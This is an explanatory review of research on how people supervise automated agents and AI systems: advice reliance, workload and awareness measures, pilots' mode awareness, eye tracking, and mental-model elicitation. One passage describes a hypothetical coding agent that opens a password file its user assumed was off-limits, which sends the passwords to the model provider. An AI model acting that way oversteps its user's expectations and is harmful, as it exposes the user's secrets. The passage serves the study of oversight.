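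A student with a small bonus at stake can sensibly accept advice more readily, since most of the advice is good and both kinds of mistake cost the same. A supervisor should prefer the 83 if rejecting a good plan means a short delay and accepting a bad one means a collision. Researchers can't settle this from accuracy alone, so they have to ask the people who run the operation how serious each kind of mistake is.

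The problem is likely to grow as agents improve. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told people before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. A fuller display helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable aid, but did not make them less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one. People probably check an agent's reasons less closely when they expect it to be right. They would have even less cause to check an agent that errs once in a thousand actions, so an experiment in which a quarter of the advice is wrong may make operators seem more alert than they would be at work.

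A fuller display sometimes leads to worse decisions. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency lowered both sensitivity and the rate of rejecting bad advice. A long explanation can be persuasive simply because it is there, and someone who only skims it may take the detail as a sign that the agent has done its work.

Labelling each recommendation with the agent's confidence brought no overall benefit in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues. Half of the participants saw a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident", which meant a 90 per cent chance of being right, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60 per cent. They rejected more advice when the label was "somewhat confident", but they rejected good advice as well as bad, took longer and rated their workload higher.

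One reason may be that neither label was grounds for rejecting a plan. Advice with a 60 per cent chance of being right is still better than the alternative unless the operator has found something wrong with it. The label was useful only as a prompt to check, and it did not make the fuller display more helpful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had more success with pilots who received advice about ice on the aircraft, but the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Pilots could do well by rejecting all the low-confidence advice, which some reported doing.

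Telling people to be careful has not worked either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment with the same kind of task where some participants received a message whenever their trust was poorly calibrated, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller display again improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload, but the messages brought no further improvement.

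These results come mostly from novices who had one task and plenty of practice. In the 2024 experiment, they were also told after each mission whether they and the aid had been right, feedback that operators rarely get so quickly. Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure awareness, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people accepted bad advice because they missed the error on the graph or because they saw it and thought it too small to matter. Asking participants right after some of the decisions which conditions the aid had taken into account would distinguish the two.

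### Measuring workload beside awareness

Answering such questions adds to the operator's workload. In the convoy experiments, people answered 54 awareness questions over three missions. The questions arrived as messages from the commander while everything else continued. People then rated their workload for the missions, so their ratings cover answering the questions as well as supervising. Every group had the same number of questions, but if a fuller display makes them easier to answer, the group that uses it may report a lower workload for that reason alone.

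Measuring workload can also reduce awareness. A second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, measures how much attention an operator has to spare, but it takes some of the attention that the operator would have used to notice a change in the agent's plan. A slow answer to a live probe may come from poor awareness or from a busy moment, so researchers shouldn't use it to measure both awareness and workload.

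The simplest way to keep the measures from interfering with each other is to use them in separate missions. Each operator can do some matched missions with awareness questions, some with a second task and some with neither, in a varied order. If operators make the same decisions with and without measurement, the measurement probably did little harm. Workload ratings should come from missions without awareness questions where possible. Tatasciore and colleagues asked for a workload rating from 1 to 10 after each mission, with five seconds to answer, so the rating did not compete with the decision.

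Measuring bodily signals doesn't interrupt the operator, but the results need careful interpretation. In the second convoy experiment, average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw reasons had smaller pupils than those who did not (about 3.45 mm against 3.77 mm), which suggests that the reasons saved some mental effort. However, pupil size also depends on lighting and where a person looks, and it varies a good deal between people. With about 17 people in each group, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.045) could easily be due to who happened to be in each group. Measuring the same people with each display would be more convincing.

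Researchers often report that a fuller display had "no effect on workload" when they have found only a non-significant difference in ratings. In the second convoy experiment, the average workload rating was 67.0 out of 100 without reasons and 62.8 with them, a fall of 4.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations for 20 people per group, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 4. If the smallest rise that would matter is 5 points, these data are good evidence against a rise that large. They are not evidence that workload stayed the same, because they are also consistent with a fall of 10 points.

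Choosing that smallest important difference before the experiment makes a null result useful. If the whole interval lies below the limit, the result can show that a display's burden is low enough for adoption. An interval from −15 to +15 would mean that the experiment was too small to tell.

A workload rating can also stay level because people adjust how hard they try. An operator who finds a panel too long to read may ignore it and then truthfully report no extra workload. In the Army aviator study, the average rating was about the same with and without the extra panel. Performance measures can help detect costs that ratings miss. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* proposes one that compares how quickly a person handles several sources of information at once with the speed expected from how they handle each alone. If a fuller display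 slowed people down more than expected, the measure would show a loss of efficiency even if they felt no strain. The method has so far been demonstrated only on data from one participant.

### What the averages say about performance

Tatasciore and colleagues cite Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, alongside earlier reviews, as evidence that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

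These findings are compatible because Rajabiyazdi asked about the average over all studies comparable to the ten, including those not yet run. Ten studies of such varied displays leave a wide margin of error around that average. "Task performance" can also include speed, fuel use or the number of targets found, none of which has to improve when people get better at judging advice.

The pooled figure also depends on which displays the analyst compares. In the first convoy experiment, showing the reason reduced acceptance of bad suggestions by about 1.1 standard deviations, but showing both the reason and the age of the report reduced it by about 0.3. An analyst who always compares the fullest display with the simplest would use the smaller figure, while one who compares "reasons" with "no reasons" might use the larger. A few such choices, all reasonable, could decide whether the average is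 significant. A designer will usually learn more from the one or two experiments whose display and task resemble their own.

### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Much of the case for measuring awareness rests on the idea that people who know more perform better. Endsley has long argued this, and in a 2019 review she presented the published studies as strong evidence that scored probes predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticize this review for selecting results by statistical significance in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*.

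In a study of 20 people, a correlation between awareness and performance has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation is 0.2, the results of small studies will scatter around that value, and some will pass the threshold by chance. A reviewer who keeps only the significant positive results from studies of this size will find an average above 0.44, whatever the true correlation is. This selection also makes the hypothesis that awareness improves performance nearly impossible to refute, because the studies that count against it are left out.

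The remaining evidence after the criticism is the moderate association between awareness and performance reported in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which means awareness scores account for around 9 per cent of the variance in performance. That is too little for an awareness test to replace a test of decisions.

A modest correlation between awareness and performance is consistent with Endsley's theory, which treats awareness, decisions and performance as separate stages. Even a well-informed operator can fail at the later ones. The relation may also be curved, as *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports, and an ordinary correlation can understate a curved relation. Both points are fair reasons not to dismiss awareness over a modest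 correlation, but they also weaken the claim that raising awareness will noticeably improve what operators do.

Even a strong correlation between awareness and good decisions would not show that a better display improves decisions, because some people are good at both. In the first convoy experiment, people who were better at mentally rotating shapes scored higher on the awareness questions and chose better routes. That ability could explain the entire correlation, in which case a display that raised awareness would not improve people's routes.

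Random assignment to displays removes this problem for the effect of the display, but the researcher still has to ask about the facts the decisions depend on. For the convoy, the best question would have been whether the commander had reported the road clear, asked just after people accepted or rejected the detour. If people who saw the agent's reason knew this more often, and those who knew it rejected the detour, that would be good evidence that the display worked by making people more aware. If people knew it equally often with or without the reason, the reason must have helped in some other way, perhaps by reminding them to use what they already knew.

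## Testing whether pilots know what mode the automation is in

An airliner's automation can control the aircraft in many ways, called *modes*, and the same pilot instruction can have different results in different modes. *Mode awareness* means knowing which mode the automation is in and how it will behave. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s, mainly with experienced pilots, and much of the best evidence comes from simulated flights that include awkward events.

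Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit where pilots use the same display to set either a rate or an angle of descent. On that display, a rate of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who enters that angle when the automation is set to take a rate will descend about four times as fast as intended.

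This kind of confusion may have caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French commission of inquiry, the aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, whereas a descent angle of 3.3 degrees would have meant roughly 900. The pilots did not correct the descent in the last minute before the aircraft hit a mountain. The commission thought they had either confused the modes or set the wrong value, but could not establish which. Flight recorders preserve what an aircraft did and what its pilots said, so investigators often have to guess what the pilots believed.

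### Modes that change without a command

Pilots who press a mode button know they have requested a change, but the automation also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can select a vertical speed for a climb. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed drops too far, the automation switches to another mode to protect the speed. The pilot has to predict such changes or notice them while doing other work, as did the Army aviators whose software took over tasks without requesting approval.

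A mode can also change as a side effect of some other action. Sarter and Woods, citing a magazine report, give the example of an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had set earlier, so the automation was about to level off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that phase switched the automation to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. The crew realised this only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

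Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot must not have known how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude. They are probably right, but their only evidence is the pilot's action, so critics could call this conclusion circular, as they do the concept of situation awareness.

### Surveys of automation surprises

An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something the pilots did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. The easiest way to study these surprises is to ask pilots about them. In a 1989 study by Earl Wiener, about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods put the same statement to 737-300 pilots, and about two thirds of the 135 who replied agreed.

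They also asked for descriptions of surprises, which were more useful than the ratings. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the pilots had not changed the cruise altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft reached the point where its automatic descent should have begun, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the automation made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

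Pilots reported 63 problems with *vertical navigation*, a group of modes that follow a programmed path up or down, and 28 with mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 problems involved data entry, largely because the airline was using three versions of the software at the time. The counts therefore partly reflect conditions at one airline.

Surveys are good for finding out what goes wrong, but not how often. Pilots can't report a misunderstanding that no flight has yet exposed. As one pilot in a later simulator study put it, "I never knew that I did not know this." Only 15 per cent of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply.

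### Staged events that reveal a wrong belief

In that simulator study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods built the problems from the survey into a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the 20 airline pilots who took part, 14 had flown automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The table gives results from less routine situations.

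| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up an automatic approach | The aircraft won't descend unless the pilot first dials a lower altitude | 8 of 20 did not dial it and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level |
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left this step out |
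| Leaving the approach mode during the final descent | Only three methods work | 7 of 20 knew none of them and 3 knew all three |
| Climbing too steeply in vertical-speed mode | The automation will change mode to protect the airspeed | 11 of 20 did not know |

The approach is a good staged event because pilots with the right belief act visibly differently from those with the wrong one. The simulation doesn't pause, and nothing warns the pilot that this is a test. A pilot who knows the rule might still forget to dial the altitude, so the researcher needs to ask the pilot about it afterwards.

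In the other three situations, the researchers asked pilots what they would do or what would happen. Answers are weaker evidence than actions because pilots may not mention a step they would perform from habit. In another paper in the same report, Sarter and Woods write as if the pilots had actually failed to disconnect the throttle during an abandoned takeoff, which overstates the result.

A correct response doesn't guarantee understanding either. Four pilots said straight away that they would disconnect the automatic throttle, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Anyone scoring only the responses would have concluded that this pilot understood the automation.

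The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols disappeared from the display pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the researchers did not time this precisely. When asked how the automation would now behave, 54 per cent answered correctly. That matches 7 of 13 pilots but no whole number out of 20, so some pilots were probably not asked.

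Pilots learn from a staged event the first time they meet it, so each pilot gives only one usable observation per event and the results are imprecise. Eight of the 20 pilots did not dial a lower altitude, for example, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. The results also don't show how often pilots lose track of the mode on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations that were likely to cause trouble.

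Sarter and Woods later used both methods with pilots of the A320, whose automation does more by itself, in a survey published in 1997 and a study of full simulated flights published in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to miss something the automation was doing or to step in too late.

### Questions during and after the flight

Sarter and Woods criticise freeze probes because pilots can infer from a question that its subject matters, and may then recall a fact they would not have thought of in flight. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to their own study, in which they asked pilots what mode indications to expect just before the aircraft levelled off. They asked during quiet periods without stopping the simulation, which is less disruptive, but the questions could still direct pilots' attention to the mode indications.

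*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an experiment by Diez and colleagues with five Boeing 777 pilots in a desktop simulator of a 747-400. The researchers interrupted the pilots six times and asked them to recall the flight situation and the values on particular instruments. The pilots remembered altitude, speed, engine power and position well. They could say that a mode was engaged, but often not which one, especially in vertical navigation.

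A test of five pilots in a simulator of an aircraft other than their own can't establish how common this is. How much it matters is also debatable, since a pilot who has forgotten the name of a mode can usually read it off the display in under a second. The display doesn't state what the mode will do later, so "Will the aircraft start its descent by itself?" is a better question than "Which mode is engaged?" A pilot who has forgotten the mode's name may still be able to answer the better question.

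Questions after the flight don't disturb it, but they test what pilots know in general rather than what they had in mind at the time. In the 1994 study, 15 per cent of the pilots knew how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff but had not applied this to the abandoned takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this *inert knowledge*. An exam after the flight would not reveal this failure to apply the rule, and a staged event alone would not distinguish these pilots from those who had never learned it.

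### Call-outs

Many airlines require pilots to say mode changes aloud, and these *call-outs* give researchers a timed record without any extra questions. A correct call-out is good evidence that the pilot has read the display, but weaker evidence that the pilot understands the mode, because a pilot can read out an abbreviation without knowing what the mode does.

A call-out also shows little about what the other pilot knows, so a researcher who takes it as evidence that the whole crew is aware may be wrong. Sarter describes a case from a 2013 study by the French accident investigation bureau, in which a crew broke off a landing and had to climb to 2,500 feet. The pilot flying was busy setting altitude and heading, and did not notice that the aircraft had climbed well past its target, even though the co-pilot said they were passing 3,000 feet.

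A missing call-out is just as hard to interpret, because the pilot may have missed the mode change or may have worked it out from the aircraft's movement and not announced it. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) used eye tracking to study mode monitoring and call-outs in two-pilot crews, and found that the crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode display. It would help to ask pilots at the next quiet moment what the aircraft will do next, and compare the answers of those who made the call-out with the answers of those who did not.

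### Eye tracking

The mode display is a good target for eye tracking because it is a small, fixed area, usually at the top of the main flight display.

According to Sarter's summary, Björklund and colleagues studied 247 mode changes made by pilots and 171 made by the automation. Pilots looked at the mode display within 10 seconds of 47 per cent of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 per cent. They never checked the remaining 40 per cent. They were about as likely to check the automation's changes as their own. Failing to check is more worrying when the automation made the change, because pilots can at least remember pressing a button for their own.

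The pilot flying checked 56 per cent of the changes and the other pilot checked 65 per cent. These figures average about 60 per cent, so the 40 per cent figure seems to count each pilot's misses separately. If the two pilots' glances were independent, both would have missed the same change only about 15 per cent of the time. The 15 per cent figure may be more relevant for a crew that shares information well.

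Other studies report the share of time that pilots spend looking at the mode display. It was 4.7 per cent for pilots in an A340 simulator, and 2.5 per cent in a 2007 experiment by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens with Boeing 747-400 pilots. Glances in the 747 experiment lasted 0.4 seconds on average, so even 2.5 per cent of the time would allow one about every 16 seconds. The total time pilots spend looking matters less than whether they look soon after the mode changes.

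Gaze data can also underestimate or overestimate what pilots have taken in. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, point out that pilots notice some changes through peripheral vision, and that they sometimes look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio.

Pilots can also infer the mode from what the aircraft is doing. Sarter finds that they look much more at speed, altitude and attitude than at the mode display, which is often sensible because those readings show whether the automation is achieving the right result. Inferring the mode this way fails when two modes differ only in what the aircraft will do later. For example, an aircraft in level cruise may be in a mode that will begin the descent on time or in one that won't.

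### Looking without understanding

The 2007 experiment included this situation. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation given before the team had analysed the results, Mumaw (2000) asks whether pilots lose track of automation because they look in the wrong places or because they don't know enough about how it behaves. To separate these explanations, the researchers staged several events during a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, recorded the eye movements of ten captains and ten first officers, and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards.

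During cruise, the pilots had to enter a new altitude in the flight computer. This put the automation into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude and won't begin the planned descent unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label and done nothing. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

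An eye-tracking test alone would have counted those nine pilots as having checked the mode. Their inaction alone wouldn't prove that they had misunderstood it, because they might have planned to change it later. This is unlikely, because many pilots expressed surprise, and someone who had planned to change the mode would have known why the aircraft stayed level.

Three times, the researchers also replaced a correct mode label with one that made no sense in that phase of flight, without changing how the aircraft flew. According to Sarter, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the false label each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was inappropriate. This is weaker evidence than the missed descent, even though the result looks worse, because the aircraft was still flying correctly and a pilot who compared the label with the other instruments had some reason to ignore it. A staged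 event is more convincing if the wrong belief leads to a consequence the pilot would want to avoid.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking, control actions, what pilots say, questions about the situation and tests of pilots' knowledge. They suggest that whether the pilot takes the right action may be the best single measure, because doing so normally requires the pilot to have noticed and understood the mode. The pilot who would have disconnected the throttle out of habit is an exception, so they also advise measuring whether pilots notice and understand the mode.

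Combining these measures can also help find a remedy. If pilots never look at a new mode label, the designer could make the change more noticeable, perhaps with a sound. If they look but can't explain the mode after the flight, they need better training or a simpler system. If they look and can explain it but still don't act, they probably need practice in applying the rule under realistic conditions. In the cruise event, seven of the 16 pilots who failed to correct the mode had not looked at the label, so a more noticeable label might have helped them. It would probably have helped the other nine less.

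### Finding events to test from the system's logic

Sarter and Woods took their staged events from problems reported by pilots or observed in training. That approach can't find problems that nobody has yet encountered. In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal method for finding such problems in the design itself.

The analyst draws two diagrams. One shows the states the machine can be in and the events that move it between them, including events that need no action from the pilot. The other shows the pilot's simplified version, based on the display and the manual. The analyst also specifies which differences between the two matter for the task, since a pilot can safely ignore many internal details. The method then feeds the same events into both diagrams and checks whether any sequence leads to a difference that matters.

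A pilot's diagram may differ from the machine's actual behavior in three ways. It may put the machine in the wrong mode, leave out a change that the pilot can trigger, or include a change that the machine won't make. Six of the 20 pilots in the 1994 study held a mistaken belief of the third kind, that pressing the approach button again would cancel the approach mode.

An invented autopilot, loosely based on the logic behind the Bangalore crash, shows how the method works. It has three states, but its display has only two labels.

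| Real state | Display | What happens if the pilot dials a lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Normal descent | DESCENT | Normal descent continues to the new altitude |
| Preparing to level off, within 200 feet of the target | DESCENT | Engines go to idle and the aircraft descends faster |
| Idle descent | IDLE | Idle descent continues to the new altitude |

The pilot's diagram has only the two states shown on the display, and dialling a lower altitude during a descent changes only where the descent will end. Suppose the aircraft is descending to 5,000 feet. At 5,200 feet the machine starts preparing to level off, but the display still reads DESCENT, so the pilot's diagram stays in that state. The mismatch is harmless until air traffic control clears the aircraft to 3,000 feet and the pilot dials in the new altitude. The pilot's diagram predicts a normal descent, but the machine goes into an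 idle descent.

The display then changes to IDLE, so a pilot who looks at it can see what happened. But the pilot could not have predicted the change from the mode label, because the same label and the same action can lead to two different results. To predict it, pilots would have to learn the 200-foot rule and check the altitude every time. A designer could instead give the levelling-off phase its own label, or change the logic so that a new altitude never sets the engines to idle.

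The sequence that leads to the disagreement can also be used as a simulator test. The researcher has air traffic control clear the aircraft to 3,000 feet when it is at 5,150 feet and, just before the pilot turns the dial, asks what the engines will do. On another descent, the same clearance comes at 6,000 feet, where the aircraft will continue normally. Pilots who rely on the simplified diagram will give the same answer both times and be right only at 6,000 feet, while pilots who always expect idle engines will be right only at 5,150 feet. Only pilots who answer correctly at both heights have shown they can tell the situations apart. To find out whether pilots notice the change unprompted, the researcher could leave out the question and record how soon they look at the display and respond.

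Real flight automation has far too many combinations of states to check by hand, but software can search them. The greater difficulty is that pilots don't all have the same simplified diagram. The 1994 study shows that many believe something different from what the manual describes. Once researchers have identified the common mistakes, analysts can run the method again with each one.

The method also can't predict whether pilots will read and understand a label the display provides. VNAV ALT had its own label, so an analysis that assumed pilots knew what it meant would have found no ambiguity. Sixteen of the 20 pilots in the simulator still failed to correct the mode.

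## Drawing out people's mental models of an agent

The nine pilots who looked at the mode label and did nothing probably needed a better *mental model*, meaning the beliefs about how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour. These beliefs carry over from one occasion to the next, unlike awareness of an agent, which changes from minute to minute.

A person who correctly sees what an agent is doing now can still mispredict what it will do next if their mental model of it is wrong. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent, a language-model program that writes and edits software, cannot read files listed in ".gitignore". That list tells a version-control program which files to leave out of its records, but doesn't in itself stop other programs from opening them.

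Suppose a researcher pauses the task and questions the user. The user correctly says that the agent is searching the project folder for a fault and that the folder contains a file of passwords, but predicts that the agent won't open that file. The agent does open it, and the passwords go to the company that runs the model. Another user might make the same wrong prediction because they thought the agent was searching a different folder. Asking what the agent is doing now, as well as what it will do next, helps distinguish users who lost track of the agent from those who misunderstand how it behaves.

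In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) define mental models as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do. They admit that this definition is close to "knowledge" in general, and warn that researchers who treat the two as the same will discover only that people have to know something to do their jobs.

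Rouse and Morris also doubt that anyone can fully identify another person's mental model. In a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, people who trained by controlling a system by hand later monitored it better than people who trained by monitoring it. The experimenters inferred that the groups had different models, but such a result gives little idea of what either model contained. Researchers can also assume a model and adjust it until it reproduces people's performance, but other models might fit equally well.

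### Asking people to describe the agent

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven methods for drawing out mental models. In several, people put their beliefs into words or pictures.

In a *think-aloud* study, the researcher gives people a task with the agent and asks them to say what is going through their minds. Coders then go through the transcript with a prepared list of beliefs, such as "the agent checks its sources before answering", and mark each statement that expresses one. The researcher can count how many people voiced each belief and how many of those beliefs were correct. The method gives rich data but takes a lot of time. It typically fails because people leave things unsaid. They may stop talking when the work gets hard, and they rarely mention a belief the task doesn't call into question.

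*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) combined thinking aloud with interviews. Sixteen regular chatbot users did four search tasks on four interfaces, which differed in how much they showed about sources and the search itself. Most people's models were too abstract to explain any particular search. People could also hold contradictory beliefs, for example that the chatbot drew on both a mass of unstructured text and an orderly database. Scoring each person as having a single model would hide these contradictions. The interfaces that showed more helped people interpret the system only when their models were already more complete.

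Researchers can also ask people to explain the system to someone else, a method known as teach-back. They break the explanation into separate claims and compare these with an expert's. In Hoffman and colleagues' example of a car's cruise control, the expert's explanation contains ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete propositions, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Someone who states three propositions scores 50 per cent for completeness. Researchers need to count false claims separately, since a person could state all six propositions and add a dangerous mistake. Scorers typically misjudge an explanation when they take the omission of something obvious for ignorance.

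*Drawing a diagram* suits systems with many connected parts. The person draws the parts and labels the arrows between them. The researcher then compares the drawing with an expert's diagram and counts the matching, missing and extra arrows. A diagram can be correct but too general to support a prediction. For example, an arrow from "battery" to "route" doesn't show how low the charge has to be before a robot turns back. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which better diagrams were not associated with better predictions.

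In *card sorting*, people group cards that name parts or functions of the system, and the researcher compares their groups with an expert's. This usually shows which things a person considers similar but not why. Sorting cards into named piles is more informative. For example, a user could sort cards such as "delete a file" and "send an email" into actions the agent can take alone, actions it must ask about, and actions it cannot take. The researcher can then check each answer against the agent's settings.

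### The illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people to rate how well they understand an agent is much quicker than drawing out their mental models, but their ratings may be too high. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, then write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked and rate themselves again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The effect was much weaker or absent when people described film plots or everyday procedures, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it.

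People can easily mistake being familiar with a device, or being able to use it, for knowing how it works. Operators could make the same mistake about an agent whose display is always on screen. They should therefore rate their understanding of the agent both before and after trying to explain it. The first rating reflects the confidence with which they would normally use the agent, and any drop in the second shows how much of that confidence they lost when they tried to explain it.

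Suppose users of a plain display rate their understanding of the agent at 4 out of 7 both before and after explaining it, while users of an attractive display drop from 6 to 4. Comparing only the first ratings would make the attractive display look better, and comparing only the second would hide the false confidence it produced. Some participants should do an unrelated writing task between the two ratings instead, to check whether ratings fall for some other reason.

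A person may confidently give a wrong explanation, so the researcher still has to score the explanation itself, even when the rating stays high. Explaining also changes what is being measured, because people learn from explaining things to themselves, as Hoffman and colleagues note. A prediction test given afterwards may therefore overstate what participants understood beforehand. Giving the prediction test to a separate group avoids this problem.

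### Predicting the agent's next action

In a prediction task, people see a situation and say what the agent will do next, and the researcher compares their answers with what the agent does. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking for a confidence rating and a reason, which can reveal when a correct prediction rests on a wrong belief. When the task fails, it is usually because people can predict the chosen cases without understanding the agent.

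Suppose a coding agent makes 20 decisions, each time choosing to search, edit, run tests or ask the user. On 13 occasions it repeats its previous action. Someone who always answers "the same as last time" will be right 65 per cent of the time, so comparing people's scores with the 25 per cent expected from guessing would make them look far too good. The earlier correction for guessing also works here, with this baseline, *b*, in place of the guessing rate. With *p* again the proportion correct, it gives the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a person achieves:

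(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The table applies it to two invented people.

| | Repeats predicted (of 13) | Changes predicted (of 7) | Correct | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same as last time" | 13 | 0 | 65% | 0% |
| Person A | 12 | 2 | 70% | 14% |
| Person B | 9 | 5 | 70% | 14% |

Both people beat the baseline by a single decision, which could easily be luck. But A rarely foresees a change, while B foresees most of them and correctly predicts what the agent will do instead. B also gets four of the repeats wrong. If the main risk is that the agent suddenly starts doing something harmful, B is the more useful supervisor. The researcher should report repeats and changes separately and include enough changes to analyse.

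People may also predict that the agent will do what they would do themselves, as the ships' navigators could, so the choices of people who have never seen the agent are another useful baseline.

Marking predictions as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a large error. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) used a finer score for an agent that plays an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The agent gives each square a value equal to its estimated percentage chance of winning minus its estimated percentage chance of losing. The error is the difference in value between the square the agent chose and the one the person predicted. If the agent chose a square worth 40, predicting one worth 38 gives an error of 2, and predicting one worth −20 gives an error of 60.

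Sixty-nine people without a background in AI predicted 17 moves, using one of two sets of explanations. The groups differed visibly on one move when predictions were scored as right or wrong, and on six moves under the finer score. This doesn't prove that the finer score is better, since a more detailed scale can also show more chance differences, but the researchers found a plausible reason for the differences. One set of explanations listed the agent's top five options for its latest move. These were usually good predictions for the next move too, but not when the latest move had changed the course of the game. In those cases, people who had seen the list chose an outdated option significantly more often than people who had not. The list seems to have encouraged them to predict that the agent would carry on as before.

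### Predicting what the agent would have done

In a what-if task, people look at a decision the agent has made and say what it would have done had one fact been different. For example, they might see that a coding agent ran the tests before editing a file, and be asked whether it would still have done so if the user had said the job was urgent. The researcher finds the correct answer by returning the agent to the moment of the decision, changing only that fact and letting it choose again. People can't answer just by remembering what the agent usually does, as they could with an ordinary prediction.

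About half of the changes should alter the agent's decision, because otherwise people can score well by always answering "it would have done the same". The method typically fails when people imagine more changes than the researcher made. For instance, they may assume that an urgent job is also small, and correctly predict what the agent would do in that different situation. The question should therefore say that everything else stays the same.

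Language-model agents can also make different choices in identical situations, so the researcher needs to run each version many times. If the agent tests first in 40 of 50 runs of the original and 38 of 50 runs with the urgent message, the message probably made little difference.

### Describing and predicting the same agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both people's descriptions of an agent and their predictions about it. The agent had learned a simple war game over 30,000 games of *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by rewards. At each decision, it had to choose one of four objects on a map to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

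The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, though 78 per cent had played at least ten hours of similar games. The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the features of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group instead saw *reward bars*, which show the points the agent expects from each option, divided into types such as damage to enemy forts. The fourth group saw both. The researchers made the maps by changing one property of the scene at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. The same method could supply answers to what-if questions.

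At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored each description by giving 25 per cent for each of four basic ideas, adding a little for finer points and deducting a little for errors.

People who saw both aids gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The display accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores across those two groups, a figure calculated from the published test. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the advantage from saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

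Part of the gain may come from participants repeating what the display showed them. Forty-six people wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen the reward bars, which were only about score. People who didn't mention this could have thought it too obvious in a game with the score on screen.

Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, which is a better sign of understanding. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its estimates still included penalties for such attacks after it had stopped making them.

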